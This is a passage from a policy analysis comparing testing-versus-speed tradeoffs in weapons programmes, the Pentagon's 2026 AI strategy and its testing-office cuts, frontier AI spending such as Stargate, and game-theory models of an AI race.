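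Waiting has also given the military more options. The Air Force wants almost $50 million to begin designing an air-launched ballistic missile based on ARRW, and this design would be closer to the kind of weapon that CBO found cheaper. The Senate committee is funding Blackbeard, a hypersonic missile meant to be inexpensive, which the Army hopes to fire from its existing rocket launchers. If either works, a large early purchase of ARRW would look wasteful.

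The Air Force's refusal to buy ARRW in 2023 seems right, and the country probably lost little by it. The slow testing of glide vehicles after 2011 is harder to defend. More test flights would not have committed the country to buying anything, and they might have shown years earlier whether the missile was worth having. Klein's distinction between rushing a weapon into testing and rushing it into production applies here.

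### What stopping destroys and preserves

Hardware and written results can survive a halt fairly well. The Navy's railgun still fired after years without a publicly known test, and Japan still found its data useful enough to ask about.

Expertise is harder to preserve, because engineers take other jobs and much of what they know is not written down. Whether they disperse depends partly on what else they can work on. Lockheed Martin, which makes ARRW, also works on the Army and Navy missile, so some of its engineers could stay in the same field. The Navy had no second railgun project to move its team to. General Atomics, which had built railguns for the Army, says it is interested in arming the battleship, so some industrial knowledge has survived. However, nobody has published a count of the specialists who left.

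The battleship itself illustrates a much longer gap, since the United States has not built a nuclear-powered surface warship other than an aircraft carrier for decades. Only two U.S. shipyards can build nuclear-powered vessels, and only one company supplies the reactors. Both yards are already struggling to deliver carriers and submarines on time.

Suppliers also suffer when orders change sharply, as when the Air Force requested nothing for ARRW one year and $387 million the next. The Senate committee urged the services to avoid such large yearly changes in their purchase requests, but it also warned against long-term contracts for weapons without a mature design. The services could follow both pieces of advice by funding testing steadily until the design is ready.

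Test ranges are easier to keep open when several programmes share them. The American military has been expanding its hypersonic test facilities, partly by converting surveillance drones to track flights. Those facilities stayed open during the years when ARRW had little funding, because they were still needed to test other missiles.

Keeping a small railgun team for five more years at the 2019 budget of about $28 million a year would have cost about $140 million, or 0.6 per cent of the price of the first battleship. In 2021 the Navy had no such ship in its plans, so its decision to stop was reasonable. But if the work had continued, the Navy might now know whether the barrel problem has a solution before it designs a ship around the gun.

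## The Pentagon's 2026 strategy for military AI

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed a strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) that puts speed first. The case for testing before use may be weaker for software than for missiles or railguns. A missile test destroys the missile and a railgun test wears out the barrel, while software is cheaper to try out and engineers can correct it after it reaches the troops.

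In the six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, Hegseth describes military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins". He wants the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use *alignment* to mean that a system pursues the goals its developers intended, but Hegseth doesn't define the word. The passage is about speeding up a bureaucracy, so he may have meant agreement among offices. Either way, he ranks one risk above another without estimating either. In terms of the decision rule for the submarine sensor, he assumes qL, the expected loss from delay, is large but gives no value for p, the chance that a system works.

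### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth created seven "pace-setting projects", ranging from drone swarms to office software. Each has one accountable leader and must show progress to senior officials every month. Users were to demonstrate the first results within six months, by 9 July. Every service and command also had to pick at least three of its own AI projects to run the same way. The Pentagon's AI office ranks this wider group "by speed and impact".

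A system's future funding depends mainly on how much people use it and how much it affects their missions. Hegseth did not ask for a count of errors. Unless officials include errors in their measure of impact, a leader who delays a system to fix a fault will look slow. GAO found a similar incentive in ordinary weapons programmes.

The memorandum orders officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, testing and evaluation, contracting and hiring, in a list that ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". That ending suggests that testing is one of the obstacles, though the first part alone could mean making testing easier. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Hegseth also wants the military to use the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release.

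He would still test AI systems, but much of the testing that used to happen before they entered use would happen in the field. He wants "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try out the systems, report back within days and receive updates before an enemy can adapt.

President Trump repeated the 30-day rule in a national security memorandum in June. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) welcomes the removal of many old barriers. But it points out that the memorandum made the reliability of AI one of its four priorities and gave no office the responsibility or funding for it.

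### Results by December 2026

Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, told a House subcommittee in May that the office had launched all seven projects (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes what most of them are for. Stanley's office also announced a June event at which troops and companies would build software for two of the projects (CDAO, 2026). Several projects involve *AI agents*, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

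| Project | Aim | Publicly known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with and against AI, including drone swarms | Call for company proposals by May |
| Agent Network | Agents that help plan campaigns and carry out attacks | Launched |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster combat simulations | Launched |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons in hours | Software-building event in June |
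| Project Grant | Deterring adversaries through changing pressure | Launched |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for all three million staff | 1.2 million users by May |
| Enterprise Agents | Agents for office work | Software-building event in June |

GenAI.mil has spread fast. About 40 per cent of the department was using it by May, although Stanley reported training for only 30,000 people, or one trained person for every 40 users. The portal began with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, almost eight months after Hegseth asked for new models within 30 days. Updating a model already on the portal may be quicker than adding another company's.

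The Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and by mid-August it had made no statement about the projects' progress. No results seem to have become public since. In the autumn the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that the office's website now named only two officials. Spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and targeting. Hegseth had asked for single accountable leaders and "transparent metrics for results". The projects may have produced good results in secret, which outsiders cannot check.

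The strongest evidence for the strategy comes from Maven's use in the 2026 war with Iran. Stanley credited his office's systems with helping American forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cutting the time to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. He told Congress that the question was no longer whether such systems worked. Kane and Chaudhry report that on the war's first day, commanders used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets.

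However, his figures measure speed and use, and he gave none for accuracy. Maven also dates from 2017, so its performance reflects years of development more than a strategy that was then a few weeks old. Stanley himself credits placing engineers beside the software's users. The military did this again during the war, when technical experts prototyped dozens of apps alongside staff at Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies (Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

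### What Replicator delivered

The Pentagon had already tried to field autonomous weapons by a deadline. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, mostly drones, by August 2025. She wanted to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists about $1 billion in funding that the Pentagon obtained or requested over three budget years.

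Hicks did consider feasibility. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman recall that before she committed, her advisers checked whether enough designs were nearly finished and judged the goal ambitious but realistic.

Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the military had received hundreds of drones by the deadline. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), but any number in the hundreds is less than half of 2,000, the minimum that could count as "multiple thousands". Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract, though those drones could not help defend Taiwan until they were delivered. Supporters argue that Replicator's real achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons, which may prove true.

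Asia Times, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, blames delays, rising costs and software trouble for the shortfall. Hicks and Sherman list testers among the many offices whose approval can slow a programme, but waiving tests would not fix the other causes of delay they describe, which include late budgets, fragile supply chains and a shortage of American drone makers.

Hicks and Sherman contrast this with the MRAP, an armoured truck that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon produced, tested and fielded the trucks all at once, and casualties among troops riding in them were about 75 per cent lower than in the lighter Humvee. But the MRAP had an almost unlimited budget, and the concurrent approach worked because the truck used proven technology and nobody doubted that it was feasible.

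The Pentagon's current drone programme holds competitions before placing orders. After the second "Gauntlet" competition, in September 2026, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Testing before buying suits small drones because companies can bring working models and the military can compare them quickly. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Officials were still working out its organisation in December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

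### Fewer independent testers

Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office in 1983, partly because of the Sergeant York gun's failures in trials. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He argued that it did redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

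Counts of the office's earlier size differ. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees, while members of Congress, in a letter of protest from Senator Warren's office (2026), cite a GAO figure of 126 authorised civilian posts. The office has recovered slightly since the cuts, to 45 civilian posts in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

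GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to the letter, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on the Pentagon's fast track as of February 2026. GAO was also concerned that the services might be using the fast track to avoid realistic testing. By May the office had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected its work, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website.

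The cuts are partly defensible because the services carry out the tests themselves. Former officials told Defense One that a smaller office might offer poorer second opinions without making weapons less safe. GAO agreed that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But a service that wants a weapon has a motive to interpret the results generously, as the Navy did with its aircraft jammer.

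Hegseth's strategy also gives independent testers more to do, because if field use replaces some earlier trials, someone without a stake in the system has to collect the results and look for faults. But the 2025 cuts left the office's staff without access to its central test data for about two months.

The Pentagon could test faster without testing less. In December 2025 GAO recommended that programmes involve testers from the start and test both the weapon and digital models of it in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, but according to the congressional letter, it had addressed none of them by August.

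### When field use can replace a test

The decision rule for the submarine sensor counted only the money wasted on a device that fails. Faulty AI can also do harm before anyone corrects it. If that harm costs H, testing first beats racing when

(1 − p)(C + H) > T + pqL

For software, C, the money at stake, is usually small because engineers can patch a program without rebuilding a fleet. The choice then depends heavily on H. Suppose a program has a 90 per cent chance of working, its tests cost 2, and there is a 25 per cent chance that a rival exploits the delay and causes a loss of 20. The right-hand side comes to 6.5, so testing first is better only if C and H together exceed 65. An office assistant with C = 5 and H = 5 should therefore go straight into use, while a targeting program with C = 5 and H = 100 should be tested first.

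Drones in Ukraine show where speed is useful. Stanley noted that Ukraine makes millions a year, many for less than $1,000 each, but he valued its ability to find and fix battlefield problems quickly even more than the low cost. The fighting also produces a lot of evidence. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026) reports that nearly 24,000 multirotor drones and more than 35,000 fixed-wing drones were hit in August 2026, or about 1,900 a day. If an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a drone that spends a year in trials may be tested against jammers no longer in use and pass. The operator usually learns within minutes whether a drone has worked, and losing one costs little.

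Frequent use reveals common faults quickly. A fault that affects one use in 100 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 300 uses. For a fault that affects one use in 10,000, reaching the same probability takes about 30,000 uses, more than twice the number of targets struck in the whole Iran campaign.

Somebody also has to recognise the failure. A drone's operator knows when it misses, but when a program mistakes a school for a command post, the strike may destroy the evidence, and investigators may take months to establish what was there. At 1,000 targets a day, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about one wrong target a day. Reviewers might catch it, but *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes software built for a pace that leaves little time to check.

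Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates can make operators trust a system too much. They also cite an April 2025 benchmark on which leading models answered between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions incorrectly. Those models are long out of date, so the wide spread is more useful than the exact rates. A model's success at one task is also weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

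Army experience in 2026 fits this. Paul Damchik, an adviser on Army intelligence, said in November that automatic target recognition had "really earned its place" but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). One likely reason is that engineers can check whether a program has found the tank in a photograph, but may never know for certain whether it has judged an enemy's intentions correctly.

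Copies of the same software can also fail together. Suppose a commander has 1,000 drones, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. About 100 will fail, and the commander can plan for that. Now suppose all 1,000 run the same program, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a fault that a new kind of jamming would trigger. If the enemy uses that jamming, the average loss is the same, but there is a one-in-ten chance of losing every drone at once. Small skirmishes won't reveal the fault if the enemy saves the jamming for a major battle.

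Success in one war also does not guarantee success in the next, because both the enemy and the software can change. China's forces could jam signals and plant false information in ways that Iran's could not. By September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), after a dispute over the limits the company set on their use. Maven's record in Iran therefore depended partly on a model that the Pentagon was abandoning. Under the 30-day rule, every field record would become outdated in the same way unless testers ran a standard set of checks on each new model. Most of those checks could be automated, which would keep T small.

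Hegseth's approach therefore suits office software, logistics tools and cheap drones under an operator's control, where failures are visible and limited. For targeting and intelligence analysis, the military could run a new program alongside the existing process and compare their answers before anyone acted on the new program's. That would provide evidence from real operations while avoiding most of the harm from the program's errors. The argument for learning through use is weakest for large swarms, missile warning and anything connected to nuclear weapons. The military will seldom use these systems in earnest, and an early failure could be disastrous, so they need demanding trials beforehand.

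### How fast is China moving?

Hegseth's memorandum treats military AI as a race but never names China. He writes that the United States already leads its adversaries in integrating military AI and must build on that lead.

Stanley discussed China mostly in terms of money. He cited estimates that the Chinese state had invested $150 billion to $300 billion over recent decades in the energy and computing that AI needs, compared with tens of billions in coordinated American federal spending. But he told the subcommittee that private spending on AI infrastructure had exceeded $400 billion in 2025 alone. The Chinese estimate leaves out private companies, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, comparing only government spending probably makes the United States look further behind than it is.

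Spending on power stations and computers indicates what China might be able to build, as the American estimates of Soviet missile production in 1958 did for the Soviet Union. It doesn't show what Chinese forces have in service. Neither Hegseth nor Stanley offered evidence of how quickly Chinese units receive new AI software or how well it works, which anyone would need to know to estimate how much a month's delay would matter.

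China's advantage is better documented in drone manufacturing. Hicks and Sherman write that DJI, a Chinese company with state support, had nearly cornered the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts, which left the American military trying to avoid Chinese suppliers. It would matter a great deal in a long war if Chinese forces could replace drones faster than American forces. Installing new AI models within 30 days would do little to help the United States replace drones faster. More factories would help, and the Pentagon can pay for those without skipping any tests.

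Stanley told Congress that American forces "excel at adoption and fielding", and that adversaries could compete only by controlling the computing and energy behind AI. If he is right, the United States has some time to test its riskier systems before using them. Kane and Chaudhry add that military advantage depends more on how widely a force uses a system than on fielding the most advanced one first. Operators tend to bypass tools they don't trust, so skipping evaluation could slow the AI adoption that Hegseth wants.

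## The cost of frontier AI programmes compared with weapon programmes

The AI industry, whose models Hegseth wants the military to adopt within 30 days, spends money faster than any weapon programme. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. That quarter's spending exceeds what the Pentagon expects the whole of Golden Dome to cost.

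Rising expenditure is different from cost growth, which needs an approved baseline. Sentinel breached the Nunn-McCurdy law because each missile was going to cost more. A technology company that doubles its budget may simply be buying twice as many computers, and its published forecast is a plan that it can revise every quarter. Fitzgerald lists the four companies' forecasts for 2026, in billions of dollars:

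| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

These figures include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Only a small part of the increase clearly comes from rising costs. Stocktwits' *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics* reported that Microsoft expected in April to spend about $190 billion, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices, which had therefore added about 15 per cent to its bill. Its $5 billion cut in October reflected late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies, so it was hardly a saving.

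OpenAI gave investors a spending forecast, which is closer to a baseline. In February 2026 it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, and in July a private presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The forecast rose by 43 per cent, which would be a critical breach if it were a rise in a weapon's unit cost, but OpenAI may have been planning to buy more computing, and the July figure may cover infrastructure that the February one left out.

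### Stargate from announcement to late 2026

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, announced Stargate, a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) said that they would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately" and that SoftBank would have financial responsibility. It did not say how much computing power the money would buy, so the $500 billion cannot be used as a baseline for later costs.

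The arrangement soon changed. Heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* described OpenAI and the cloud computing company Oracle building without SoftBank, at a time when the joint venture had reportedly signed no contracts. Stargate became a name for a group of sites. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, counted seven in the United States in April, with more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity, about as much power as New York City uses at its peak. Oracle was due to own the computers at five of the sites and SoftBank at two.

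The most advanced site is at Abilene, Texas, where construction began in 2024, before the announcement. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate when each building began operating. IT power is the electricity that the computers use, excluding cooling.

| Buildings | In operation by | Total IT power at the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | 103 megawatts |
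| 2 | December 2025 | 206 megawatts |
| 3 and 4 | Late May 2026 | 412 megawatts |
| 5 and 6 | September 2026 | 618 megawatts |
| 7 and 8 | November 2026 (projected) | 824 megawatts |

The last date may be too early, since Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete" on 20 November.

Crusoe, the builder, finished the first building in about a year, which Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* calls the fastest construction it has measured. The third and fourth buildings were due in March 2026, a year after work on them began. Epoch AI thinks they opened about two months late, but Cleanview reports that they were still not online in June. Oracle said in March that the site "remains on schedule", according to Tom's Hardware, and shareholders have sued the company over its disclosures about the construction. A delay of two or three months on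 a one-year job is an overrun of 17 to 25 per cent, compared with averages of 49 to 71 per cent for the three groups of weapons in Glass's study, though a data centre is also much simpler to build than a missile.

The trouble came mostly from the power supply. A new data centre in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, so OpenAI's partners decided to build their own gas power plants, some with turbines derived from jet engines. Nobody had proved such designs at this scale. During its first winter, Abilene lost service for days at a time because of power and cooling faults. Crusoe's chief executive has put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. A typical building without chips or its own power station costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, so Crusoe paid roughly $8 billion to $10 billion more per gigawatt to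 avoid waiting for the grid.

That haste did not get Abilene to a gigawatt first. Amazon began building a data centre for Anthropic in Indiana at about the same time and connected it to the grid. By Cleanview's measurements, the Indiana site passed one gigawatt in March 2026, with five times Abilene's capacity. This is only one pair of sites, and a grid connection like Indiana's might not have been available in Texas. But the contrast resembles the one between Atlas, whose engines were nearly finished when the hurry began, and programmes that rushed to build around an unproven part.

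OpenAI has also changed its plans. In March it dropped an expansion at Abilene because the site would not have power for it for at least a year, and decided to put newer chips in a different data centre (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*). In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus is larger than the seven earlier sites combined.

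Nobody has published how much of the $500 billion has been spent. Nearly halfway through the four years, Epoch AI puts the cost of the complete Abilene site at $31.2 billion, about 6 per cent of the total. Spending on unfinished sites would raise that share. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects $53 billion for the second Texas site, which had no computers running in July. Both estimates come to about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so they seem to be based on the same assumed price and cannot show whether a site has gone over budget.

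The total bill is a poor measure of cost growth. Abilene's computers cost about $30,600 for each unit of computing equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The projected cost at Shackelford, which will use newer chips, is about $14,600. Shackelford is expected to cost 70 per cent more than Abilene but do more than three times as much computing. Weapons seldom get cheaper in this way from one generation to the next.

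### What it costs to train a model

Training a frontier model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a single run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. These figures cover only the final training run, and developers also pay for experiments and for models they never release.

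Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public gives a broader and more recent figure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on running its models for customers. Research and future models therefore took about 80 per cent of the two sums combined, whereas development accounts for only 18 per cent of the F-35's estimated cost. Most of the money in a fighter programme goes on building copies, so a test before production can protect it. A finished AI model costs almost nothing to copy, so a test meant to save money has to come before the large training run, or before the data centre is built.

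AI developers can estimate a large model's errors before building it by training small models and extrapolating, much as Klein's engine makers learned from a preliminary model. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that errors fall fairly predictably as a model's size, training data and computing grow. The method is less reliable for predicting which jobs the finished model will do well, and it cannot show what customers will pay. Scherer saw the same weakness in early weapon tests.

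### Customers, partial results and other uses

AI companies have customers who can refuse to buy, so their sales are better evidence of value than a sponsor's forecast. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Google's cloud business had a backlog of $462 billion in orders in April, according to Fortune (2026). A weapons developer usually sells to one government that has already promised to buy, so years can pass before anyone outside the programme judges the product.

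But some of this demand is circular. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's suppliers, investors, competitors and customers. When Google invests in Anthropic and Anthropic orders computing from Google, the order adds to Google's backlog before any outside customer has paid for the result.

AI investment also pays off in stages. OpenAI could use the first building at the Abilene data centre more than a year before the last was ready, whereas a half-built missile system has no deterrent effect. A company releases several models a year and soon finds out whether people will pay for them. These releases would work as gates if further funding depended on the results. But power plants and data centres take years to build, so companies are committing money for 2028 before they know how their 2027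 models will sell.

If an AI project fails, its assets are usually easier to reuse than those of a weapon programme. After OpenAI gave up the Abilene expansion, Microsoft took the site, while the hangar built in Idaho for the nuclear-powered aircraft stood almost empty. But Microsoft was ready to take the site because the whole industry wanted more computing power. If demand for AI fell everywhere at once, the chips would have few other buyers, and they would already be losing value as newer chips halved the price of computing.

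No single body can stop spending on frontier AI the way Congress or a president can stop a weapon programme. Each company's board decides how much to spend, though lenders and shareholders can make it harder to raise money. In July Alphabet, Google's parent, reported record profits, but its shares fell more than 7 per cent after it raised its spending forecast by $15 billion. The ratings agency Moody's warned that such plans could "threaten credit quality" at six companies, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Alphabet kept the higher forecast in October. A company with profits that large can ignore unhappy shareholders for some time, unlike one that depends on borrowing.

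### Contracts that outlast a pause

Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, and Kahn reports that it must pay for much of this even if it uses little of it. Chip leases may bring the total to $750 billion. Forlini counts $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion, so the figure depends heavily on what is included. Some contracts last a year and others 20, while most of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, or $1 for every $44 of its cloud commitments.

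OpenAI has passed much of this risk to its partners. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no debt and spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment in a quarter. Its five-year contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion (Scott, 2026), an average of $60 billion a year, while OpenAI expected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026. It forecasts $350 billion in revenue in 2030 and expects to use up $278 billion in cash between 2026 and the end of 2030.

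Oracle has to build data centres before it is paid for their use. It spent $55.7 billion on them in its 2026 financial year, 11 per cent above its own guidance (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). In November it raised $20 billion by borrowing and selling shares (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). It says the OpenAI contract is now fully funded, but it does not expect its operations to bring in more cash than it spends until the second half of its 2028 financial year. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would be left with the chips and the debt.

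These commitments make a pause frightening, but they are a weaker reason against one than their size suggests. A payment that a company must make whether or not it pauses should count no more than a sunk cost. The decision should depend on how much revenue the company would lose by pausing, because it needs that revenue to make the payments. A pause in training need not stop sales of existing models, and the company could use its idle research computers to serve more customers if there were enough demand.

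A company's reserves determine how long it could do this. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, by Mowshowitz's reading. OpenAI depends more on investors continuing to believe in its growth. A company with large reserves has the margin of safety that Jervis described for states. Each new fixed commitment reduces that margin, even if it made sense at the time.

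### Does a company that waits lose its market?

AI companies face a dilemma like the ministry's. A company that waits might lose customers to a rival, or it might let the rival pay for the mistakes and then copy the result cheaply.

Anthropic argues for the first possibility. According to Mowshowitz, the company says in its prospectus that it plans to use AI to build better AI, and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails. If each model speeds up work on the next, a company that starts late could fall further behind every month. A company seeking investors has reason to present its spending as unavoidable, but the warning is plausible because Anthropic's customers are free to leave.

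Yet Anthropic's history shows that a latecomer can catch up. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic opened its competitor, Claude, to customers in March 2023. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's forecast for the year averages about $9 billion a quarter. Because customers switch easily, a company that falls behind risks losing them but can also win them back.

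In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had about $13.9 billion left after paying to run its models for customers, and it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research. By a rough calculation, if it could have stopped that research and saved all the money, it would have come out ahead unless waiting lost it about 70 per cent of the $13.9 billion. But it could not have saved it all, because it owes much of the money regardless, and it would also have lost future growth in a business that had grown 14-fold in a year. The real threshold is therefore well below 70 per cent, and it may be close to zero for a company with its computing already under contract. A company that has not yet signed such contracts has much more to gain by waiting.

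The best evidence of cheap copying comes from China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, assuming it rented its chips at $2 an hour each. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that a comparable Anthropic model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that prices had fallen fast enough to explain most of the gap. He had an interest in playing down a competitor, but his point about falling prices fits the figures for Abilene and Shackelford.

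DeepSeek may also have trained its models on the answers of American ones, a method called *distillation*. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs of this. If so, DeepSeek benefited from being a follower, much as the British did when they learned from Soviet bomb debris, although a follower can collect a model's answers through an ordinary account.

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are still Chinese and still some months behind. A follower can therefore obtain much of the capability after a modest delay and at a lower cost, though that cost is hard to establish. It is less clear that a follower can also win customers, because businesses may pay a premium for the best model and little for one that others give away. Waiting therefore suits users who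 need a capable model, including most government departments, better than companies whose business depends on selling the best one.

### Government programmes

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that would match or surpass people at every mental task). It wanted Congress to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and funding, and it wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies high priority.

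The need for public money is no longer a strong argument for a government AI programme. The wartime atomic project cost about $2 billion, perhaps $35 billion in today's money, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now spend that much in about two weeks. A government could still provide things that companies find hard to get, such as quick permits for power stations and protection against spies.

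Everyone could also check whether the Manhattan Project had succeeded, because its bomb would either explode or not. General intelligence has no agreed test, so a programme to build it could run for years without anyone being able to show that it had failed. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission offered little evidence of a comparable Chinese effort. The Manhattan Project had raced a German bomb programme that turned out to be far behind, although nobody in Washington could safely have assumed so in 1942.

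The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered on 24 November 2025, is narrower, although his order compares it with the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform and use AI on problems in fields such as fusion energy and new materials. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems and 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working capability on one of them.

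Starting with one problem is a sensible way to test feasibility before spending heavily, and scientists can check whether a new material works. The order provided no money and left funding to Congress. Unlike Stargate, the Genesis Mission therefore has an outside body that can approve a budget, compare later costs with it and refuse to pay more.

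## Game-theory models of an AI race

The decision rule for the submarine sensor treated the rival's behaviour as fixed. Game theory studies choices in which each side must consider what the other will do. Since 2013, researchers have used it to model a race for AI powerful enough to give its first owner a lasting advantage, and they disagree about whether two sensible rivals would race.

Suppose two states, A and B, are developing the same AI system, and each can either test it thoroughly or race. The prize is worth 100. If both make the same choice, they split it equally, and if only one races, it takes the whole prize. If one or both race, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which neither wins anything and each loses D.

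A state that races alone has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing D. If D is 50, the state's expected payoff is 80 − 10 = 70. The table gives A's payoff first in each pair.

| D = 50 | B tests | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 50, 50 | −10, 70 |
| A races | 70, −10 | 30, 30 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, because racing gets A 70 rather than 50 if B tests, and 30 rather than −10 if B races. The same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 30 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had tested. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and a promise to test would not solve it, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

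| D = 200 | B tests | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 50, 50 | −40, 40 |
| A races | 40, −40 | 0, 0 |

When D is 200, racing alone is worth only 40, so neither side wants to abandon joint testing. But if A expects B to race, A will race too, because 0 is better than −40. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Joint testing and joint racing are both *equilibria*, meaning neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

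Whether the rivals test or race depends on how much they trust each other. With D at 200, A should test only if it thinks B is more than 80 per cent likely to test. If D were 1,000, 19 per cent would be enough. Fear of defeat raises the confidence a state needs. If D is 200 and a state left behind also loses 100 when its rival wins safely, the figure rises to 92 per cent. Such fear, like Senator McMahon's of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, can start a race between states that would both prefer to avoid one.

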